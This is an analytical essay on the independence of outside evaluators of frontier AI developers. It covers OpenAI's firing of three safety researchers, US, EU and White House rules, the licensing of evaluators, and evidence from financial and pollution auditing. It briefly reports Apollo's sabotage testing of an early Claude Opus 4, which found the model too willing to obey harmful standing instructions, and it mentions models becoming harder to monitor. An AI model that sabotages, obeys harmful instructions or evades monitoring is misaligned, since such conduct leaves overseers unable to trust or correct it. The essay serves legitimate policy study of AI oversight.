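Evaluators also depend on the employees who explain the records to them. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (relayed in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said in a statement that day that an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

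Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the reasons the employees say they were given. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied ever sharing. Wang said the reason she was given was accessing an executive's email.

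On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They described the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and said OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work. By their account, Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and had discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

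According to the letter, Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three also denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor.

OpenAI replied the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reported that OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but the company did not say what the breach was.

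OpenAI's statements about METR's part in this are hard to reconcile. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of it did concern such work. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI, in comments to *Fortune*, did not link the firings to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face attack. METR declined to comment on the firings.

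Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. A company may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, but without those details nobody can check OpenAI's account. The researchers naturally give the version most favourable to themselves. Both sides may also be sincere. If OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, Korbak could believe he had followed them while the company believed he had not.

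This dispute would be more unusual in accounting, where an auditor is supposed to get the information even if an employee's full answers annoy a manager. An evaluator is entitled only to what the developer has agreed to share, so an employee who tries to help can disclose too much.

### What the firings mean for evaluators

The researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. But not knowing what the three did wrong is enough to make employees more cautious, even if they don't think the firings were unfair.

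Even moderate caution among employees could deprive an evaluator of a lot of information. Suppose five engineers know about a gap in the company's monitoring, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one mentions it is 83%. If worry about their jobs reduces each engineer's chance to 5%, that falls to 23%. If nobody did mention it, the evaluator could not tell whether the engineers were afraid or had nothing to report.

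The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and it announced a new assessment with METR on 16 November, less than six weeks after the letter. That month it gave evaluators much less access than an employee has, but no public evidence shows that the firings were the reason.

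In the same letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Apollo's agreed list of employees partly does this, because an engineer on the list has clear permission to talk. If Korbak's account is right, he seems to have lacked that permission for at least some of what he told METR.

A better rule would let any employee answer questions within the scope of the assessment and protect employees from punishment for honest mistakes about where the scope ends. The company would still have some protection because the evaluator is bound by confidentiality too, so a secret disclosed to METR by mistake is much less dangerous than one disclosed to a competitor or a newspaper.

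### Possible protections

Evaluators could ask, as minimum terms, that the developer agree to a fixed engagement period and end it early only for stated reasons, such as a serious security breach. When the engagement ended, the evaluator would keep the right to publish its findings to that point, under the redaction rules already agreed. Its unpublished findings would go to a board committee.

Developers need to be able to end or suspend an evaluator's access in some cases. The thieves who stole METR's key ran only publicly available models, but a company could reasonably suspend an evaluator that let intruders reach unreleased ones. A company could also use security as an excuse, so an independent board member or an outside arbitrator could decide whether the reason was genuine, preferably within days, since a six-week assessment could otherwise end before anyone ruled.

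Public notice of withdrawal would be easier, and an evaluator can get much of the benefit by announcing each engagement when it starts. OpenAI and its evaluators did this in November 2026, so readers will notice if Apollo's two reports or Transluce's one never appear. However, some companies might refuse to begin an engagement on these terms. METR offered its silent exit to preserve working relationships, and without it the pilot might have had fewer than four participants. This concession was more reasonable for a first attempt than it would be for METR's next exercise.

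Notice that an evaluator's work had ended would not explain why. A developer could cite scheduling problems, and an evaluator hoping to work with it again might not dispute that. Financial auditing rules address this by requiring the departing firm to state, in a letter to the SEC, whether it agrees with the company's account. An evaluator could do the same only if its confidentiality agreement allowed it. The broad clause in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts would require the company's permission.

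A duty to hire a replacement would stop a developer from ending outside evaluation after a bad result. It would also give the developer a reason to shop for a lenient evaluator, and Lennox's study suggests that some companies would succeed. The old evaluator should therefore be free to brief the new one, as auditors do. There may also be no suitable replacement. Only a few organisations could take over from METR inside Anthropic, and some of those have financial ties to the company. A developer could search in good faith for months while it continued to train models.

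Access guaranteed by law would most directly address the pressure METR described, because a developer could no longer threaten to withdraw it. In an early statement explaining that it was not an auditor, METR said that how far it expanded its evaluation work would depend partly on whether governments mandated access.

A legal right of access would have to belong to particular evaluators, or to those a public body appointed. If the law required a developer only to admit some qualified evaluator, the developer could still replace METR with another, and METR would have nearly as much reason as it does now to stay on good terms with the developer. The law would also need to cover access to staff, not only documents. US audit committees must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. An engineer worried about a model would need at least that much protection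 before telling an evaluator something the company had not approved.

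## What laws and standards require

As of December 2026, no US law in force requires a frontier developer to hire an outside evaluator. Illinois will be the first state to require it, starting in 2028. The European Union already expects outside testing of the riskiest models, through a code that several large developers have signed. Six American companies have promised the White House to hire auditors by the end of the year. Most of these rules concern payment and access. None appears to require that evaluators rotate or that developers explain why they dropped one.

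### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved, but it could comply by reporting that none were. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, though a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee the developers.

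Neither state requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual audits, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit it. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations and the developer's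 internal controls for meeting them. On the narrower reading, the auditor might not have to check whether the company reports safety incidents on time.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the fee must be the only financial interest between them, and it cannot depend on the result. The second condition is close to the accountants' ban on contingent fees. Both conditions suit an evaluator like Apollo that only charges for its work, but they are harder to apply to the others. Goodfire could not audit Anthropic if Anthropic still owns part of it. The free tokens that METR uses for its own research might count as a financial interest, but the tokens it needs for testing probably would not. Accenture has a business group built around Claude, and someone will have to decide whether that is a financial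 interest in Anthropic or only an incentive to stay on good terms with it.

Illinois's rules on access are much stronger. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Developers may redact parts of their public safety documents, but from 2028 at least one outsider will have a legal right to read those parts, whereas an evaluator working under contract has to negotiate for that access.

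In Illinois, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Investors can read a financial auditor's opinion in the auditor's own words, but the public may see only the developer's summary of an AI auditor's opinion. Without anyone lying, that summary can shorten "complied, except that the monitoring of internal agents could not be tested" to "complied".

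The main weakness of the Illinois audit is that each developer writes the framework it is audited against. If one company promises to have outsiders test every major model before release, and another promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate, both might then release a model with no outside test. The first would have broken its framework, but the second may pass its audit if it held one meeting to consider testing. A company that expects a strict auditor therefore has some reason to promise less. The law limits this by requiring every framework to cover certain subjects, including cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from the developer's own use of its models, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. But a framework can cover a subject without making any claim that an auditor could prove false, which was Cotra's complaint about the companies' public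 claims.

State law also does little to protect employees who talk to outside evaluators. California protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but this doesn't extend to reports made to an outside evaluator. Illinois will require an anonymous internal reporting process with monthly updates to the employee who made the report, but as Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, those reports also go to the company or the state. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. An engineer who told METR about a broken monitor would still rely mostly on the employer's goodwill for protection.

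### The European code and the power behind it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

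Signatories to the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. They can also skip it if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days. A developer that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception may apply often because there are so few evaluators.

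The code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. Anthropic's standard of October 2026 has a very similar definition. Neither sets a threshold for the share of income from one client, like the accountants' 15%, so an evaluator that earns a third of its income from one developer cannot tell whether it qualifies as independent.

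The code is more concrete about scope than any American law. It calls for adequate access to the model, which can include its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also suggests at least 20 business days for evaluating most risks. METR had about that long to evaluate GPT-5 and less time for earlier OpenAI models.

The rules on publication depend on when the testing happens. Evaluators' reports on an unreleased model go to the European AI Office with the developer's own report, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A contract with terms like those in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts could still keep a finding from the public. After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access for research on systemic risks. Signatories may not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing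 what they find, provided the evaluators follow basic rules of conduct. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The ban on retaliation is the closest any of these instruments comes to protecting evaluators from losing access over unfavorable findings, but it covers only released models, which are already the easiest to test.

The code is backed by the European Commission's stronger power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can use this power if a developer's information is not enough to judge whether it complies, or if there are signs of systemic risk. It can demand access through an interface or to the source code, and fine a company that refuses. The developer cannot choose or dismiss the experts. METR lacks this kind of access right in America, though the Commission is meant to use it when something seems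 wrong rather than for routine annual audits.

The EU's Digital Services Act also applies rules like those for financial auditors to audits of technology companies. The largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor may not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, must promise not to in the following 12, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. If the auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why. The platform may remove confidential information from the public version of the report, but regulators receive the full text and the reasons for each removal. The Act includes almost every safeguard that frontier evaluators lack, but it does not require a public notice when a platform changes its auditor.

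### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of xAI) signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee review the results. President Trump described the commitments as "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the administration announced no way of enforcing them.

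The companies agreed dates for these promises in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives them in full:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee.

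The companies therefore have to hire an auditor a month before they need the standards that the auditor would presumably test. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

A bigger gap, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that the Accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm that helps to design a developer's controls and then gives them a favourable report. A financial auditor could not do that, but the Accord has no rule against it. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but she is right about the text. A developer could meet the deadline whether it hired a frontier AI evaluator, a large accounting firm or a small consultancy with a narrow brief.

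The board committee resembles the audit committee in finance, but it only reviews compliance, and managers may still choose who does the work. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force that agreed the dates, knows this difference from his time as SEC chair from 2017 to 2020, when he supervised the PCAOB.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Accord as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary promises when nobody has agreed on methods. The case would be stronger if the companies had also promised to publish their auditors' names, terms and fees, which would take little effort and would let outsiders judge what had been promised.

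### Bills before Congress

None of the proposals below is law. The most detailed is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would license private "independent verification organizations", and each large frontier developer would have to hire one.

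According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, these verifiers would also assess whether a developer's framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Developers would then gain much less from writing a vague framework, but verifiers would have to make the judgement that Cotra thinks nobody can yet make with confidence. CAISI could revoke a verifier's licence for serious failures of independence, obsolete methods or breaking the rules. AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, a guide for businesses that buy AI tools, reports that verifiers would audit developers twice a year and have full access to their records, staff and systems.

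The developer would still select its verifier from the licensed ones, and would have to replace any verifier it dismissed. A listed company that drops its auditor is in roughly the same position, but dismissing a verifier would not require a public notice or a letter from the departing verifier.

The draft would also block some state laws on AI development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The effect on independence would depend on what replaced them. A federal system with licensed verifiers would be stronger than the Illinois audit in most respects, but a federal law that blocked the state laws without requiring verifiers would leave no audit requirement.

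Obernolte and Trahan later introduced one part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Duball reported at the end of September that President Trump still opposed federal AI legislation.

Anthropic proposed a different plan in a confidential bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was not precise enough and that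 it would rewrite it. The lack of a licence requirement has some appeal for evaluators, since they would not need a government's approval to criticise companies that the government favours. But it would also let developers choose bad evaluators, and Anthropic, which wrote the proposal, is a developer.

### AEF-1 and guidance from governments and developers

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups that includes METR and Transluce.

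The independence conditions rely heavily on disclosure. They cover concurrent jobs but not recent ones, and do not bar an evaluator merely because a competitor of the developer owns part of it.

Transluce's policy follows AEF-1, but the standard binds only evaluators that choose to adopt it, and no outside body appears to check whether they comply. An evaluator that misdescribed its funding would risk its reputation, but it would not face inspections like those the PCAOB conducts of audit firms. AEF-1 also cannot compel developers to agree to its terms. Its main practical use is in negotiation, where an evaluator can tell a developer that it will not accept weaker terms than its competitors do. This works only if the competitors also refuse weaker terms.

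Other bodies have published guidance with even less force. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the EU, issued best practices for third-party evaluators in July 2026. Common methods would make it easier to notice an evaluator's poor work, which is one part of a PCAOB inspector's job. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its members use third-party assessments to complement their internal ones "where appropriate", and the developer decides when that is.

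### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels based on how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies considerably on information from the company. At the second, the auditor looks more widely at the organisation, sees more non-public information and takes less of the company's information on trust. The third and fourth levels move toward continuous auditing, and at the fourth the auditor should be able to detect problems even if the company is actively trying to deceive it. Rival governments might want that sort of assurance before signing a treaty.

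The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels need technology and methods that do not exist yet. On this scale, METR's work inside Anthropic is probably moving toward the second level, while six weeks of work with a handful of OpenAI's models is closer to the first.

Accountants use a simpler scale. An annual audit gives "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, and the lighter review of quarterly accounts gives only "limited assurance". Auditing standards accept that a careful audit can miss a fraud if managers forge documents and lie consistently. The fourth level for AI therefore requires more than financial auditors claim to deliver. The requirement is stricter because AI developers themselves warn that their products could do far more harm than misleading accounts, which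 can ruin investors.

Even labelling reports with a level would help. People who hear "independently audited" may imagine something like an annual audit, even if the evaluator had only three weeks with a model and a questionnaire. A label would be harder to misread, as long as the evaluator, not the developer, assigned it.

### The instruments compared

A dash means that the instrument, or the published accounts of it, contain no rule on the point.

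| Instrument | Who selects and pays | Scope | Publication | Rotation and ties | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (law) | Developer, if it wants an evaluator | – | Developer reports how far evaluators were involved | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act (law from 2027) | Developer, if it wants an evaluator | – | Developer describes its use of third parties | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Developer; fee cannot depend on result | All reasonably necessary material, unredacted | Developer posts a summary within 30 days | No financial interest beyond the fee | Must still have an audit each year |
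| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developer; no financial dependence | Adequate access, information and time | To the AI Office, within confidentiality terms; after release, delay normally capped at 30 business days | No operational or management dependence | No retaliation against those testing released models |
| EU AI Act, appointed experts (law) | European Commission | Commission can demand access, including source code | To the Commission | Experts must be independent | Developer has no power to dismiss |
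| White House Accord (pledge) | Developer | Whether internal controls work | Board committee reviews compliance | – | – |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developer, from a licensed list | Records, staff and systems | – | Licence at risk for failures of independence | Must hire another licensed verifier |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer must have independent audits | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's bill (unpublished until leaked) | No licence needed | – | – | – | – |
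| AEF-1 (voluntary) | – | Minimum access | Minimum transparency | Disclosure; asks about concurrent jobs | – |

The last two columns of the table have the fewest entries. Legislators have copied the auditing rules on fees and access to records but mostly ignored those on relationships that last too long or break down. They have also let developers choose their evaluators nearly everywhere. The exception is the EU's power to appoint experts.

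### No inspector for the evaluators

No organisation has legal authority over frontier AI evaluators like the PCAOB's over financial auditors. Illinois will require audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In accounting, that phrase refers to specific standards written by a professional body, but auditors of frontier AI safety will have to work out for themselves what it means.

Before 2002, large audit firms reviewed each other's work, which gives some idea of what to expect if frontier evaluators did the same. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report, which came out within weeks of Enron's collapse. Deloitte had not looked at the Enron audit. Firms that expect their competitors to review them in turn have little reason to be harsh. Frontier evaluators would have even less reason, because they also collaborate and hire from one another.

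Government inspectors seem to do better. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the PCAOB inspect local firms and some in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries differ in other ways, but this is one of the better comparisons available because auditors did not choose whether they could be inspected.

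PCAOB inspectors also found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and about 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the rate across all audits, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for AI evaluations, but a lower one would be surprising, because auditing is a mature profession with written standards and a regulator that can shut a firm down.

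Inspectors have conflicts of interest too. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly because former PCAOB staff at the firm had obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. The PCAOB had hundreds of employees at the time. An inspectorate for frontier AI would have to recruit from the few organisations it inspected, and its staff would probably return to them.

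### What licensing could add or damage

The best reason to license evaluators is that an inspector could read material withheld from the public. A licensing body with access to METR's files could have checked the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the November report and confirmed that the work was sound without publishing any secrets. Licences could also include the standard terms of engagement that Brundage and colleagues propose, and add rules on early termination.

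Proposals for licensed private overseers predate the current bills. In 2019, Jack Clark, now a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI safety. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted and license private regulators to compete at achieving them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition should produce better methods than a government office could write, but it could equally produce more lenient ones, because each company picks its regulator. The scheme therefore depends on a government that can measure the outcomes and is willing to withdraw licences.

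It is hard to withdraw a firm's licence when few other firms can replace it. After Andersen collapsed, only four very large audit firms remained. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, the Justice Department let it pay $456 million instead of prosecuting it, partly because officials worried that destroying the firm would harm the audit market. If CAISI licensed three evaluators and found that one had been far too friendly to a developer, it would face the same choice with even fewer replacements.

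New rules can also drive firms out of a field. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed US companies in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those firms had generally done worse work than the ones that stayed, so investors probably gained. Frontier AI has fewer than 600 evaluators to begin with. Accenture, which has the most business with developers, could bear the costs of a licence most easily, while a nonprofit with a few dozen staff would struggle most.

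There is a shortage of people to audit frontier AI developers. If a full audit of a developer's safety framework took ten times the 27 person-weeks that METR spent on its study of Anthropic's research, it would take 270 person-weeks. AI Tool Briefing lists four developers that the Great American AI Act would cover. Auditing each of them twice a year would take 2,160 person-weeks, or about 47 people working full time, nearly twice METR's technical staff. Even annual audits would take 23 people working full time. This may be why the Illinois legislature set the start date for 2028.

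If CAISI licensed evaluators, it would be judging organisations that do similar work to its own, since it tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It would also depend on those same developers for access. And it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. The PCAOB is more distant from the government and has its own funding, so it is better placed to report unwelcome findings, though the 2025 attempt to abolish it showed that Congress can still threaten it.

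It would make sense to register evaluators before licensing them. Any evaluator that audits a frontier developer to satisfy a law would have to register, publish its funding and conflicts of interest, and let a public inspector read its files. No evaluator would need permission to start, and those that only test publicly available models would not have to register. Inspectors would spend the first few years learning what good work looks like and publishing what they found. Once enough evaluators had passed inspection that regulators could do without any one of them, regulators could credibly threaten to withdraw a licence. The PCAOB had an easier start, since almost 600 audit firms had registered by the autumn of 2003, little more than a year after the Act that created it.

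## Whether weak safeguards change the findings

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether AI evaluators reach different conclusions when the developer pays them, chooses them or controls what they publish. The best causal evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed who hired and checked the auditors, and false reports fell sharply. AI evaluators have published some unwelcome findings despite weak safeguards, but outsiders see only the assessments that developers allowed to take place.

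### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

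Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible factories around the state's two largest cities. They left 240 under the old system and made three changes for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
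- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees. The other factories reported paying 24,000 on average.
- They had engineering colleges make unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

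Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to report a false reading, which implies a rate of about 6%. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

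Some audit firms worked in the same year at factories with the new terms and at factories without them. They reported more truthfully under the new terms, so the experiment changed how auditors behaved and did not just replace dishonest firms with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Separating the effects of the first three would have required testing all eight combinations, with only about 59 factories in each. They also expected the changes to reinforce one another. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would have kept benefiting from a reputation for leniency despite occasional checks. Without checks, a well-paid auditor could have taken a bribe on top of the fee. Some non-randomised evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

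The Gujarat paper warns that its results may not apply to other sectors, and AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in important ways. Nobody has accused METR or Apollo of selling reports without doing the tests. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but no instrument can measure whether a model would sabotage its developer. Still, Gujarat's old audit system already had rotation, certification and the threat of losing a licence, and more than a quarter of its audits were false. Copying those rules for AI evaluators would probably achieve little if the developer still picks the evaluator and nobody repeats the work.

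### Auditors who identify with the client

Most of the misreporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, since auditors know whether they have taken a reading. Psychologists have also studied auditors who favour a client without realising it.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) described an experiment in which people read the same information about a fictional company for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. The researchers then asked participants for private estimates of the company's true value, and offered a reward for coming close to a figure from impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors. Since the reward gave participants a reason to be accurate, both groups seem to have believed their own estimates.

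In another study that the three psychologists described, professional auditors from a large firm were also more likely to accept a company's ambiguous accounting if they imagined that the company had hired them. Bauer (2015) found that auditors who identified more strongly with a client agreed more with its preferred accounting, though reminding them of their professional identity reduced the effect.

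These findings matter for evaluators that refuse fees, because the participants had little or nothing to gain by pleasing the client. The participants also played their roles only briefly, whereas METR's team at Anthropic works among the company's staff for months. But a real evaluator has colleagues who review the draft and critics who will read the report. The laboratory studies are good evidence that the bias exists, but they can't be used to estimate its size in METR's work.

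Disclosing a conflict of interest may not correct for the bias it causes. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help other people guess the value of the coins in a jar, and paid some advisers more when the guess was high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not have to, and their listeners failed to discount the advice enough. People who read evaluators' reports closely may be more sceptical than the volunteers in this experiment, but the result casts doubt on the approach of AEF-1 and METR, which both rely heavily on disclosure.

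### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a paid evaluator giving a developer bad news. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic as writing that it had "contracted with" Apollo to test the model for sabotage. The contract is private, so outsiders don't know the fee or whether Apollo could have published its advice if Anthropic had objected.

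Anthropic itself published the advice in the safety report released with the finished model in May 2025. It was under little pressure from competitors to be so open, since Google and OpenAI had both recently been criticized for late or missing safety reports (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic changed the model before releasing it, but apparently did not ask Apollo to test the final version. A commenter quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called this a strange choice, but thought much worse of companies that admitted no risks. According to the essay on the safety report, a second test would have been useful because the early version was too willing to obey harmful standing instructions, and such an obvious fault can hide subtler ones. Once Anthropic had fixed it, another outside test might have been almost as informative as the first.

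In a financial audit, the auditor gives an opinion on the accounts after the client has corrected them. Apollo gave its opinion only on the uncorrected version of the model. Anthropic could therefore publish Apollo's advice at fairly little risk, because it could present the problem and the solution together. Anthropic doesn't seem to have punished Apollo for the advice, at least in the short term, since Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release that September.

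### METR and Anthropic's July models

METR's most serious disagreement with Anthropic was about the models the company had on 15 July 2026. On 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two parts. Anthropic must see its models improving, or expect them to improve, at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

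METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to Brinsa, METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

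Anthropic did not immediately comment to the Associated Press. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, later wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra, who had no part in the study, thought Anthropic had already met the threshold.

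In this finding, METR contradicted Anthropic on an important point despite the company's broad right to redact. But it is an imperfect test of METR's independence, because news that a company's research has doubled in speed is not obviously bad for a company about to sell shares. It was more embarrassing that Anthropic's public report had understated the speed-up. The finding also came 16 weeks after the date it concerned, which is slow for an early warning.

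METR also judged Anthropic against a rule that Anthropic had written and recently changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since its previous report. The change may have been an improvement, but an audit client cannot rewrite the accounting standards used to audit it.

METR had also criticised Anthropic's evidence earlier, in its review of the February risk report. It said that a staff survey Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and too few answer options, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research.

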